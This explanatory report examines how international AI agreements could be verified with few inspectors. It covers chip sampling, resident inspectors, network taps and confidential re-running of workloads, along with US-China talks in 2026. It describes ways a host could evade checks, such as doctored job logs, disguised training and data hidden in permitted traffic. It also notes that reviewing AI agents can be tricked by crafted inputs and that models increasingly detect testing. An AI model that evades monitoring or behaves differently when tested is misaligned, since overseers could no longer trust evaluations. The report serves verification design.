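# Verifying international AI agreements with few inspectors

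## What AI inspectors would check, and how many there might be

Verification of an international AI agreement is the whole process by which the governments that signed it judge whether the others are keeping it. The agreement would be a treaty, or some looser pact, that limits how its members develop or use artificial intelligence. No known agreement of this kind provides for inspectors, so any account of how the checking would work has to draw on similar cases, such as treaties on nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons. Over several decades, states have checked those treaties with satellites, cameras, seals, paperwork and people on site.

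On-site inspectors are the hardest of these to supply. Specialists who understand large AI systems are scarce, and governments are reluctant to let foreign officials into their most valuable laboratories. An early agreement might therefore have to rely on very few inspectors, and people disagree about whether that would work. Some think a handful would be enough if they had full access to a few leading laboratories. Others would leave most of the work to automatic monitoring and send people only when the data look odd. Sceptics think that having so few inspectors may lead governments to believe they know more than they do. Another worry is that a small foreign team in a hostile state would be an easy target.

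### What an agreement could limit

The most obvious thing to limit is large training runs. In a training run, a developer feeds an AI model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. For the biggest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. An agreement could ban runs above a certain size, require permits for them, or only require governments to announce them.

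An agreement could also cap the size of data centres, measured by number of chips or electrical power. This is cruder than capping training runs, because it also restricts companies that only want to serve customers, but outsiders can check it far more easily. A more ambitious agreement might restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design, program and test their successors. Supporters fear that progress could otherwise become too fast for any government to follow.

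Most proposals express their limits in compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, which comes mostly from those specialised chips. Limits on dangerous capabilities themselves would be much harder to inspect. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a comparison of past arms control regimes published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the host government will dispute that judgement. Counting chips is closer to the chemical inspector's task, because chips are physical objects that are either present or not, and a large number of them needs a large building and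 a lot of electricity.

However, compute is only a proxy for what governments care about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a limit that catches every worrying model this year may miss some next year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 still largely apply. Compute is least suited to tracking automated research, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon with no change in the chip count or the electricity bill.

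### One rule, from declaration to finding

To illustrate the vocabulary of verification, suppose an agreement requires governments to declare in advance every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is only an assumption for the calculations.

How big is such a run? Assume that one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and that a real training run gets 40 per cent of that. A data centre with 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reaches the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 50,000 chips it needs 58 days. In general

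operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time,

so someone who knows the type and number of chips and the number of days can put a ceiling on the run without learning anything about the model. That is a large part of the appeal of compute to people who design agreements. The host gives away little.

The process starts with a declaration. A company tells its government where the run will take place, how many chips it will use, and when it will begin and end. The government passes this information to the inspectorate, the body that employs and sends the inspectors. The facility then becomes a declared site, meaning that a party to the agreement has listed it and opened it to checks. An undeclared site is a facility that should be on the list but isn't.

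The next step is monitoring, which means collecting data on what a party does, whether through people, instruments or satellites. A meter at the declared site could send hourly power readings to the inspectorate. Inspectors could also set up portal monitoring, in which they permanently watch everything that enters or leaves a site without going inside. Here, they would check chip deliveries at the gate. Other governments would use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, which need no help from the other side. For an AI agreement, Andersson Sundén and colleagues envision using power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer.

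Suppose the government has declared no large run for the spring, and the meter shows the 100,000-chip hall at full load for 60 days. That is enough for a run of twice the threshold, but inspectors couldn't tell from power data whether the company had done such a run, answered customers' queries, or trained many small models that fall under no rule.

Inspectors might compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list, read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and question the engineers. The company will want to hide a good deal from them, such as its customers' data and the weights of its models (the internal numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy). The usual compromise is managed access, which means inspection under rules that let the inspected party hide secrets unrelated to compliance. For instance, the company might show how many chips each job used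 but black out what the job was for. It is hard to decide how much inspectors should let a company black out, because a cheating company would use the same rules to hide violations.

A visit to a declared site can be routine. If one party suspects a warehouse that another has not declared, it needs the right to a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice.

Inspectors finish by reporting a finding, a statement of what they established. A strong finding might be that one job occupied 100,000 chips for 60 days and no declaration covers it. A weak one might be that the logs for eleven of the days are missing and the company blames a disk failure. Verification ends when the governments judge whether the finding amounts to a breach.

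Findings also differ in scope. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, distinguishes between the material a state has declared and all the material it has. In its report for 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For 61 others that had accepted the same extended inspection rights, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. An AI inspectorate would face the same gap, since it could be quite sure about every building on its list and still know little about buildings missing from it.

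Detection probability is the chance of finding a given violation within a stated time. For inspections, it depends on how likely inspectors are to visit the right place and how likely they are to recognise the violation once there. Even good inspectors are unlikely to visit the right place if they make few visits, and even a large inspectorate will struggle to recognise a violation if it can see only redacted logs.

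### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed to talk about AI. President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington in September 2026, which ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. On 25 and 26 September, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews staff, quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

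Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the hotline, or what each side would have to tell the other. The hotline could still help in a case that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, where AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries and the other government has to show that it is not mounting a deliberate attack. But it wouldn't help a government find out how many chips the other side is running, since it carries only what the people at each end choose to say.

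Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. The US broadcaster VOA reported the following week that none of the written statements from the talks include the understanding.

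This is an oral understanding, and its specific content comes from one side's minister. It would also be poorly suited to inspection. Inspectors couldn't tell from the size of a data centre whether an officer really weighed a machine's recommendation or just pressed the button, and no military would let a foreign official watch.

In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026). He may object to a global body but be willing to accept rules that Washington and Beijing settle between themselves, though he hasn't said so. If so, he seems to have ruled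 out an international agency with its own staff, but he might still accept American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's sites.

None of the accounts of either summit mentions inspectors, site visits, a list of facilities or a limit on training. Before Shenzhen, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which would give neither side anything to verify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times's preview of the talks, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The US government therefore already tries to control compute, but it does so unilaterally and against China.

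### How many inspectors other regimes have

Inspector capacity is the number of site visits or inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) available in a year. Existing inspection regimes give some idea of how much is normal.

The IAEA is the largest of the inspection bodies considered here. It applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states in 2024, and counted 191 states with agreements in force by the middle of 2025. Its annual summary for 2024 gives the number of facilities and activities but not the number of inspectors. The newest figure for time in the field is from 2023 and comes from the head of its safeguards department, quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Starting in the last years of the Cold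 War, an American team lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched what came out of the gate, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Sites | Work in a year | Time in the field | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No headcount in the summary | Over 1,300 (2024) | Over 3,000 verification activities (2024) | Over 14,000 days (2023) | IAEA; Nuclear Engineering International |
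| OPCW | About 100 | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| US team at Votkinsk | 30 | 1 | Permanent watch, for 13 years | Up to 10,950 days a year (30 × 365) | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |

The IAEA's 14,000 days in 2023 work out to only about 38 inspectors at nuclear sites on an average day. Each of the 1,300 places received, on average, a little over two activities and about eleven inspector-days that year, though a reprocessing plant needs far more attention than a hospital with a few grams of material.

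Votkinsk is the surprising entry in the table, because thirty people living at one gate all year add up to nearly 11,000 person-days, not far short of the IAEA's total for the whole world. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since residents have days off and the IAEA counts days of field work, but the comparison is right to an order of magnitude. Permanent presence takes a great deal of inspector time, and whether thirty people are a large team or a very small one depends on how many gates they have to watch.

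The number of inspectors would also depend on whether the agreement has two parties or many. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with many members used an institution's staff in 47 per cent of cases. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably use two national teams, each with its own budget and access to secret intelligence. An agreement with dozens of members would be more likely to use a common agency.

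### A reference case: 93 sites and 20 visits

The arguments for and against relying on few inspectors are easier to compare with one set of numbers, so this report assumes 93 declared sites and 20 visits a year. Both numbers are illustrative, because no treaty list of AI sites exists and no government has offered to pay for any visits.

The figure of 93 at least has some basis in real data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and is unrelated to the IAEA, reportedly used satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large "AI factories" for its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. The number comes from press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* and coverage by the Turkish outlet TRT Haber. The IEA's own account of its satellite tracking, *The AI and energy nexus continues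 to evolve rapidly*, defines AI factories as cutting-edge data centres designed specifically for AI.

The sites' combined capacity had reached 17 gigawatts by September 2026, a tenfold rise in two years, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when all are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That averages about 180 megawatts per site now and nearly 540 at completion. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the average site already has power for about 120,000 chips, slightly more than the imagined hall above. It could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under a month.

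A real treaty's list would differ from the agency's. The agency chose sites that were being built or extended, so its list may omit finished data centres that nobody is extending. The 93 sites also account for only about a seventh of the world's 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Much of the rest does ordinary computing, but some of it houses AI chips, and a lower threshold would add more of those buildings to the list. An agreement that covered only the few companies at the frontier would have a shorter list. TRT Haber reports that 80 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, so a small inspectorate would not need to cover 190 countries.

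A modest staff could manage the 20 visits. If five inspectors spend five days at each site, the year's visits take 500 inspector-days, or twenty weeks of work for one team. "Few inspectors" here means staffing on that scale. The nuclear regime inspects more heavily. At the IAEA's average rate, 93 sites would get about 215 activities a year.

If inspectors make 20 visits a year to sites chosen at random from 93, and visit no site twice in the same year, each site has a 21.5 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. The average gap between visits to a site would be more than four and a half years. The chance that routine visits detect a violation at a particular site within a year is at most 21.5 per cent, because inspectors can visit the right building and still miss what happened there.

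Inspectors would also hardly ever catch a forbidden run in progress. If the 20 five-day visits come at random times in the year, the chance that any of them overlaps with a particular 29-day run is only about 2 per cent. Inspectors would usually be reading logs of what the chips did months before, from equipment that the host had controlled in the meantime.

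## The case for inspectors with full access to a few laboratories

Inspectors who lived at a site would be there for the whole of any forbidden training run, while inspectors who made 20 random visits a year would almost never catch one in progress. If only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, a small inspectorate could station its people inside those companies with access to nearly everything, and rely on cruder checks elsewhere.

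Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments can verify a slowdown in AI development without special devices, because people can walk around a laboratory and read its records. They call this whole-lab inspection. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and would like the United States and China to slow development together. They are answering a common objection that such a deal has to wait for devices that detect violations without leaking secrets, because a determined state could fool today's versions, for example by extracting a chip's cryptographic keys.

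### What the inspectors would do

Each government would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. They would work alongside the staff in offices and data centres, and could examine hardware and research projects in person. They would also get read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (the automatic record of what the chips are doing). Choussat and Khoja compare this access to that of a company's head of information security, except that the inspectors could not operate anything.

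Proponents think companies would have to build very little. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and of the jobs that staff submit to the chips. Giving inspectors access to all this might mostly mean creating accounts for them.

No team could read so much material, so AI agents would search it for possible violations and people would follow up on what they flag. Choussat and Khoja would accept either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's own agents seem a poor choice if the company might be cheating, because it could influence what they overlook. Outside agents are better but not foolproof. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that inspectors would have to make sure that the right review runs every time and that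 nobody can trick the reviewing AI with inputs designed to get around its instructions.

Inspectors could also question employees. Suppose an agent flags a job that used 8,000 chips over a weekend under the label "evaluation". An inspector could read the code and the messages about the job, then ask the engineer on Monday what it was for. These should all agree if the label is accurate, but hiding a false label would require several people to tell the same story and make the records match it.

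It is unclear how much the questioning adds. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think inconsistent answers might expose violations, but they describe interviews as adversarial and of uncertain effectiveness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's home state in the room to prevent misconduct. Having that person present protects the researcher from pressure by a foreign government, but also makes the researcher much less likely to admit to anything.

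### Which rules they could check

Whole-lab inspection is attractive mainly because it could check rules about the content of research, which a power meter can't. Choussat and Khoja consider limits on automated AI research the most important of these rules. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and find out whether those jobs are meant to make models more capable. They would track how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision, and whether any AI system has started a training run or approved a release by itself.

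Inspectors could also examine post-training, in which developers further train a model that has already learned from a vast body of data, often to give it particular skills. They could measure how much the model improves and check whether the training data are about, for example, coding or medical diagnosis. An agreement could then allow safety training and some medical work while forbidding general improvements. Inspectors might also confirm that a data centre has been refitted so that it can only run finished models.

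Inspectors with read-only access could only report violations, and their governments would have to decide what to do, though Choussat and Khoja sometimes write as if inspectors would themselves prevent violations. Some of the rules would also produce much firmer findings than others. Inspectors can establish how many chips a job used more easily than how capable a model has become. Scher explains that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that researchers can't yet predict well how a given change in training will affect capabilities. He would treat an unexpected jump in test scores as a reason to investigate further.

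### Starting before secure chips exist

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

One of Scher and Thiergart's examples is locating AI chips. In principle, a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows how far away it is. But a state holding the chip might extract the secret key that identifies it and let a different chip answer. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version of this method was at least two years away.

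The low-tech alternative is for governments to register their data centres and the AI chips inside them, and for inspectors to visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. The sample can be small. Suppose a data centre's owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding all 60 in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 chips have been moved, they need to look for about 300 to have the same chance. A small team could check either number in one visit.

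A sample only shows that the listed chips are there on the day of the visit. The owner might bring chips back for the visit or keep unlisted ones in another room. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras that the inspectors install themselves and gates that both sides watch, as at Votkinsk. They would also compare a site's electricity use with what the listed chips should need. They wrote that physical inspections could start immediately if governments granted access, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work makes much the same point. Their estimates for individual measures include under a year for chip counts and under two years for joint monitoring of gates, but they had low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume strong political will.

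Inspectors with physical access can also learn something about what the chips do. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of 128 chips can answer users' questions with very little outside traffic. An agreement could require slow connections between such groups. Inspectors could then check the network equipment in person and leave a camera pointed at it, without reading any code. But slow connections might rule out services that generate images or video, and researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips. The remaining option is for inspectors to read the code that runs on the chips, which needs no new technology but exposes far more information.

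### Why a few laboratories might be enough

Choussat and Khoja think inspectors can concentrate on a few companies because frontier AI requires many chips, which only a few firms make. If the chip makers' production and sales records match the chips at declared sites, too few chips should be left over for a large hidden project. Their case relies heavily on this accounting, because inspectors at the known laboratories would learn little about a project elsewhere.

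Expert researchers are scarce too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI, and many work at the companies inspectors would be watching. This argument will get weaker if AI systems take over the research, because a hidden project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts.

AI research may not need many chips. Scher cites a finding by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. No inspectorate could find every room with eight chips in it, so someone could do quite a lot of banned research outside the large laboratories.

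But many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so developers eventually need a big cluster to test them, and a still bigger one to build a frontier model. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the training code on large declared clusters for methods that nobody has published or declared. The inspectors might miss the secret research but notice when someone tries to use it. Inspectors at a few large sites could probably slow a hidden research programme considerably, though they couldn't rule one out.

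### How many people one laboratory takes

None of these proposals includes a headcount. The estimate below rests on illustrative assumptions, and a real inspectorate might choose quite different ones.

Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. If an inspector works 210 eight-hour shifts a year, after weekends, holidays, training and illness, that is 1,680 hours. Each round-the-clock post therefore needs 8,760 ÷ 1,680, or about 5.2, inspectors. A post staffed for only eight hours on weekdays needs about 1.24.

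Suppose a laboratory has one headquarters and one main data centre. Two inspectors watch the records and alerts at all times, so that one can go and check something while the other keeps watching. A third is always at the data centre. On weekdays, six more read code, talk to staff and follow up on anything suspicious.

| Task | Hours | Posts | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and alerts | Around the clock | 2 | 10.4 |
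| Main data centre | Around the clock | 1 | 5.2 |
| Code review, research floor, interviews | Weekdays, 8 hours | 6 | 7.4 |
| Team leader and deputy | Weekdays, without cover | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | About 25 |

Each company would need about 25 inspectors, close to the 30 at Votkinsk, who monitored only a gate. If the agreement covered five companies in each country, the United States and China would each have to send about 125 inspectors, more than the OPCW employs for the whole world. Each additional data centre would require five more people. Staffing a single permanent post at each of the 93 sites in the reference case would take about 485.

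Twenty-five inspectors working 210 shifts each provide 5,250 inspector-days a year, compared with 500 in the reference case. Inspecting three laboratories this closely would take more inspector-days than the IAEA spent in the field in 2023. Even with few sites, whole-lab inspection therefore doesn't really work with few inspectors, at least if an inspector has to be on duty in the building all night.

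That may be unnecessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, with at least two at each plant. They live nearby, work from offices at the plant during business hours, and come in at nights and on weekends when they need to. Two or three people could do something similar at an AI laboratory by reading the night's logs in the morning, and 500 inspector-days would be enough for about that many. So the inspector-days budgeted for 20 random visits could instead staff one laboratory with residents on the NRC's model.

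The comparison with the NRC makes the cheaper arrangement, in which resident inspectors go home at night, look safer than it would be under an international agreement. The NRC inspects American companies under American law and doesn't have to expect the government to help them cheat. Under an international agreement, inspectors who leave at night have to trust that nobody edits the logs before morning. Automation could reduce the night work. Scher includes full-time auditors among his 28 possible mechanisms, but he thinks automated methods such as code review would be best for monitoring declared organisations, with people stepping in when something looks wrong.

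### Computing that belongs to soldiers and spies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want their own AI computing, and they are the least likely to let a foreign inspector read their messages. An agreement could exempt them, but the exemption would have to be small. A military site with 20,000 of the chips assumed earlier could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days, and a site with 100,000 could finish it in about 29.

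Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors checking the chips don't also see something like a missile command. This would make inspections of commercial sites easier to accept, but it doesn't help where the AI computing is itself a military secret.

A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argued that inspectors won't get into classified sites, and that security agencies will resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A commenter defending the proposal, apparently one of its authors, replied that chip accounting could show whether secret sites hold enough chips to matter. If a government shut inspectors out of a known site, other countries could punish that government or sabotage the site without knowing what went on inside, since "the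 very fact that they're not revealing it is a justification for sabotage". The commenter compared this to how states treat uranium enrichment plants that refuse inspectors.

This reply shows how other governments might respond to a closed site, but they would still not know whether it was breaking the rules. Responding that way would also be dangerous between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. An agreement that lets either side attack the other's military computers whenever inspectors can't get access might be less stable than no agreement. A small declared exemption, with the chips counted but what they run kept secret, looks more realistic. The other side would then have to accept that some research goes on unseen.

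### Logs that the host controls

False records can mislead inspectors who have read-only access. With its government's help, a company might run a second system for assigning jobs to chips, and show inspectors a log full of customers' queries while the chips train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they see is the code that is running.

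Choussat and Khoja don't discuss doctored logs directly, but they imply that having inspectors work among the people who produce the logs is a safeguard. This does help, because a company hiding a large run would have to falsify the job records, explain the electricity use, and keep the project out of its messages and canteen conversations. Hundreds of employees might have to know about the run, and any of them could reveal it. Under remote monitoring, a cheating company would have fewer things to keep consistent.

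Inspectors can improve their chances by taking their own measurements. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code for a permitted job while recording the chips' power use and network traffic, which gives them a signature of that job. After that, inspectors only need to watch the measurements, and can ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. Without this baseline, Scher and Thiergart think a company could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it down, perhaps so that it takes 20 per cent longer. That would add about six days to the 29-day run, a delay that would deter few companies.

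Even honestly kept records can understate the computation used in training. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run recorded as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could try to hide forbidden work by passing it off as this repetition. An inspector who understands the code may be able to tell how much repetition is plausible, but the laboratories are trying to hire the same kind of specialist.

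### Whether either government would let them in

Choussat and Khoja admit that their proposal depends entirely on political will. They expect it to appear if AI causes mass unemployment or helps terrorists build weapons, because such dangers would affect both countries wherever the system came from. Each government would then have its own reasons to want to inspect the other's laboratories. They point out that American and Soviet leaders also distrusted each other, yet for more than two decades inspectors entered the other side's military bases and counted warheads. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" also seems to leave open the two-country arrangement they propose.

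Warhead inspections are a helpful precedent for letting foreigners into secret places, but counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to build one, whereas reading a laboratory's code might teach them how to build its AI. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and publish their research, and companies discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks, and hide spyware in hardware. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up by stealing its secrets, so in their view the country gives up little by letting inspectors in.

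They list ways in which secrets can escape but don't show that most secrets do. Scher and Thiergart consider the opposite possibility, that the United States could keep its lead through export controls and very strong security around its models, and so might not need an international agreement. The case for full access therefore depends heavily on how much the laboratories leak. An American government that believes it can protect its secrets has a strong reason to keep Chinese inspectors out. If it thinks China already has most of those secrets, it has less to lose by admitting inspectors and could learn a good deal about Chinese laboratories in return.

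If a government refuses inspectors or later expels them, Choussat and Khoja propose pressuring it with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that quietly corrupt training runs. These measures might slow its AI development, but they could do so without any agreement, and they would probably make it harder to get inspectors back in.

The governments could also agree to less than full access. Chip counts and cameras reveal how much computing power a country has but little about how its researchers work, so they should be easier to accept. They would be enough to check a cap on the size of data centres, and could help check a limit on very large training runs. To check limits on automated research, inspectors would still need the code and the messages, which both governments would least like to show them.

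## The case for automatic monitoring with inspectors as backup

Under automatic monitoring, instruments would watch every declared site continuously. People would visit only to install the instruments, check them for tampering, and follow up on readings that nobody can explain remotely. One attraction is that a government unwilling to let a foreign inspector read its laboratories' code might let a machine read it, if the machine reports only whether the code broke a rule and then erases its memory.

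Recording devices also suit a small inspectorate because they would be on site throughout any forbidden training run. Covering another data centre would mean buying more equipment instead of hiring five more people to staff a post around the clock.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They expect hardware to examine computations in more detail than people can, and at far more sites. They accept that inspectors and interviews are quicker to arrange, but think relying on people reveals too many secrets and is too unreliable for a demanding agreement. Choussat and Khoja would instead rely primarily on people, and want inspectors inside the laboratories now.

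### What has changed since 2024

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Governments could use five of them without anyone's permission: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records, and records of large payments. Another three, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the host's consent. The last two need special chips that would report their location or send an alert when someone used them for forbidden work.

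Most of the methods have precedents. The US State Department, for example, uses its Blue Lantern programme to check what happens to exported defence equipment before and after shipment. Such programmes show that governments can track goods, but tracking a chip reveals little about what it computes. Wasil and colleagues thought inspectors at a data centre could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some kind of activity log.

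Since then, researchers have worked on supplying that log. One option is to build the logging into the chips or their casing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could, for instance, count the operations that many chips perform together, but it lists the secure enclosure and the trustworthy processor inside it as future projects. Harack and colleagues doubt that new functions on the chips themselves will be ready soon. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, and new chips would take years to replace old ones. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government would also have to worry that the reporting function did something else as well.

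The alternative is to put separate devices on the cables and racks around the chips. These would work with chips already in use, and Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing them might be possible within several months with a determined effort.

### One data centre, step by step

The 100,000-chip hall from the earlier example shows how the parts would work together. Its government has declared it, and inspectors arrive to prepare it for monitoring. They compare a random sample of chips with the declared list, trace the cables, and look for equipment that doesn't belong. Like any chip count, this inspection covers only what is in the building that day, not what the chips will compute.

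Before leaving, the inspectors seal the racks and set up cameras, along with sensors for heat, sound and movement. The host can accept these measures fairly easily because they show whether someone has opened a rack but not what the chips are calculating. An unbroken seal is good evidence that the equipment hasn't changed since the inspectors saw it, but it won't reveal a hidden device that they overlooked.

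The next option is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (updated April 2026) proposes starting with the few optical cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspectorate receives the hashes, the times and some addressing information, while the host keeps the data.

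If the inspectorate later asks about 2 p.m. on 3 March, the host has to produce data whose hash matches the one recorded at that moment, so it can't quietly rewrite its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, aim to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undisclosed work out through the tapped cables. But a hash doesn't show whether the work was allowed, and a tap at one building reveals nothing about another. The paper does not cover undeclared computers.

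These taps would be cheap. By Cankaya's figures, a unit of 256 chips answering users' questions sends out less than one gigabit of data per second, little enough for an inexpensive network card. A data centre with 200,000 such chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. He estimates that about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, costing $885,000 in total, could handle a hundred times that traffic. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built from similar units. At the same price per site, equipping all 93 sites in the reference case would cost about $82 million, excluding installation, secure housings and spares.

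Taps on the links inside the building would reveal more, such as which models and data the chips load. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent to the cost of a data centre, and tapping the optical links between AI chips would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a data centre like Colossus 1, 1.5 per cent is about $140 million. So much data passes between the chips that he thinks only random sampling is practical. Copper cables also connect ever larger groups of chips, and a simple optical splitter can't tap them.

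A cheating host could still hide some information inside permitted traffic. Cankaya guesses that well-designed taps could limit this to around 100 bits per second, but nobody has tested the figure on a real data centre, and he considers it the biggest unknown about relying on these outer taps alone. If he is right, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about 2,500 years, while ten pages of research notes would take about 40 minutes. Taps would therefore be much better at stopping a secret model from leaving the building than at stopping the findings of automated research, which may fit on a few pages.

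### Running the work again

The inspectorate checks whether the work was allowed by having a separate computer repeat what was run at a randomly chosen moment. The host supplies the code, model and inputs from that moment. The computer checks that they produce the recorded result, and that the job matched the host's declaration and broke no rule. The inspectorate learns only whether the work passed.

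This computer would have access to the host's most valuable secrets, so both governments have to trust it. Harack and colleagues would put it in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country. Both governments would help to build the centre and then watch it continuously. The computer would use confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which lets both sides approve a program in advance and then run it on data that neither can see. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a version that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Each side supplies its own computer, both computers repeat the work, and the system compares their results before releasing anything.

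The samples can be small for the same reason as when inspectors count chips. A 29-day run using the whole hall makes up about 8 per cent of a year's work, so 36 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of sampling it at least once. If forbidden work made up only 1 per cent of the total, the inspectorate would need about 300 checks, which a computer could run far more easily than inspectors could make 300 visits.

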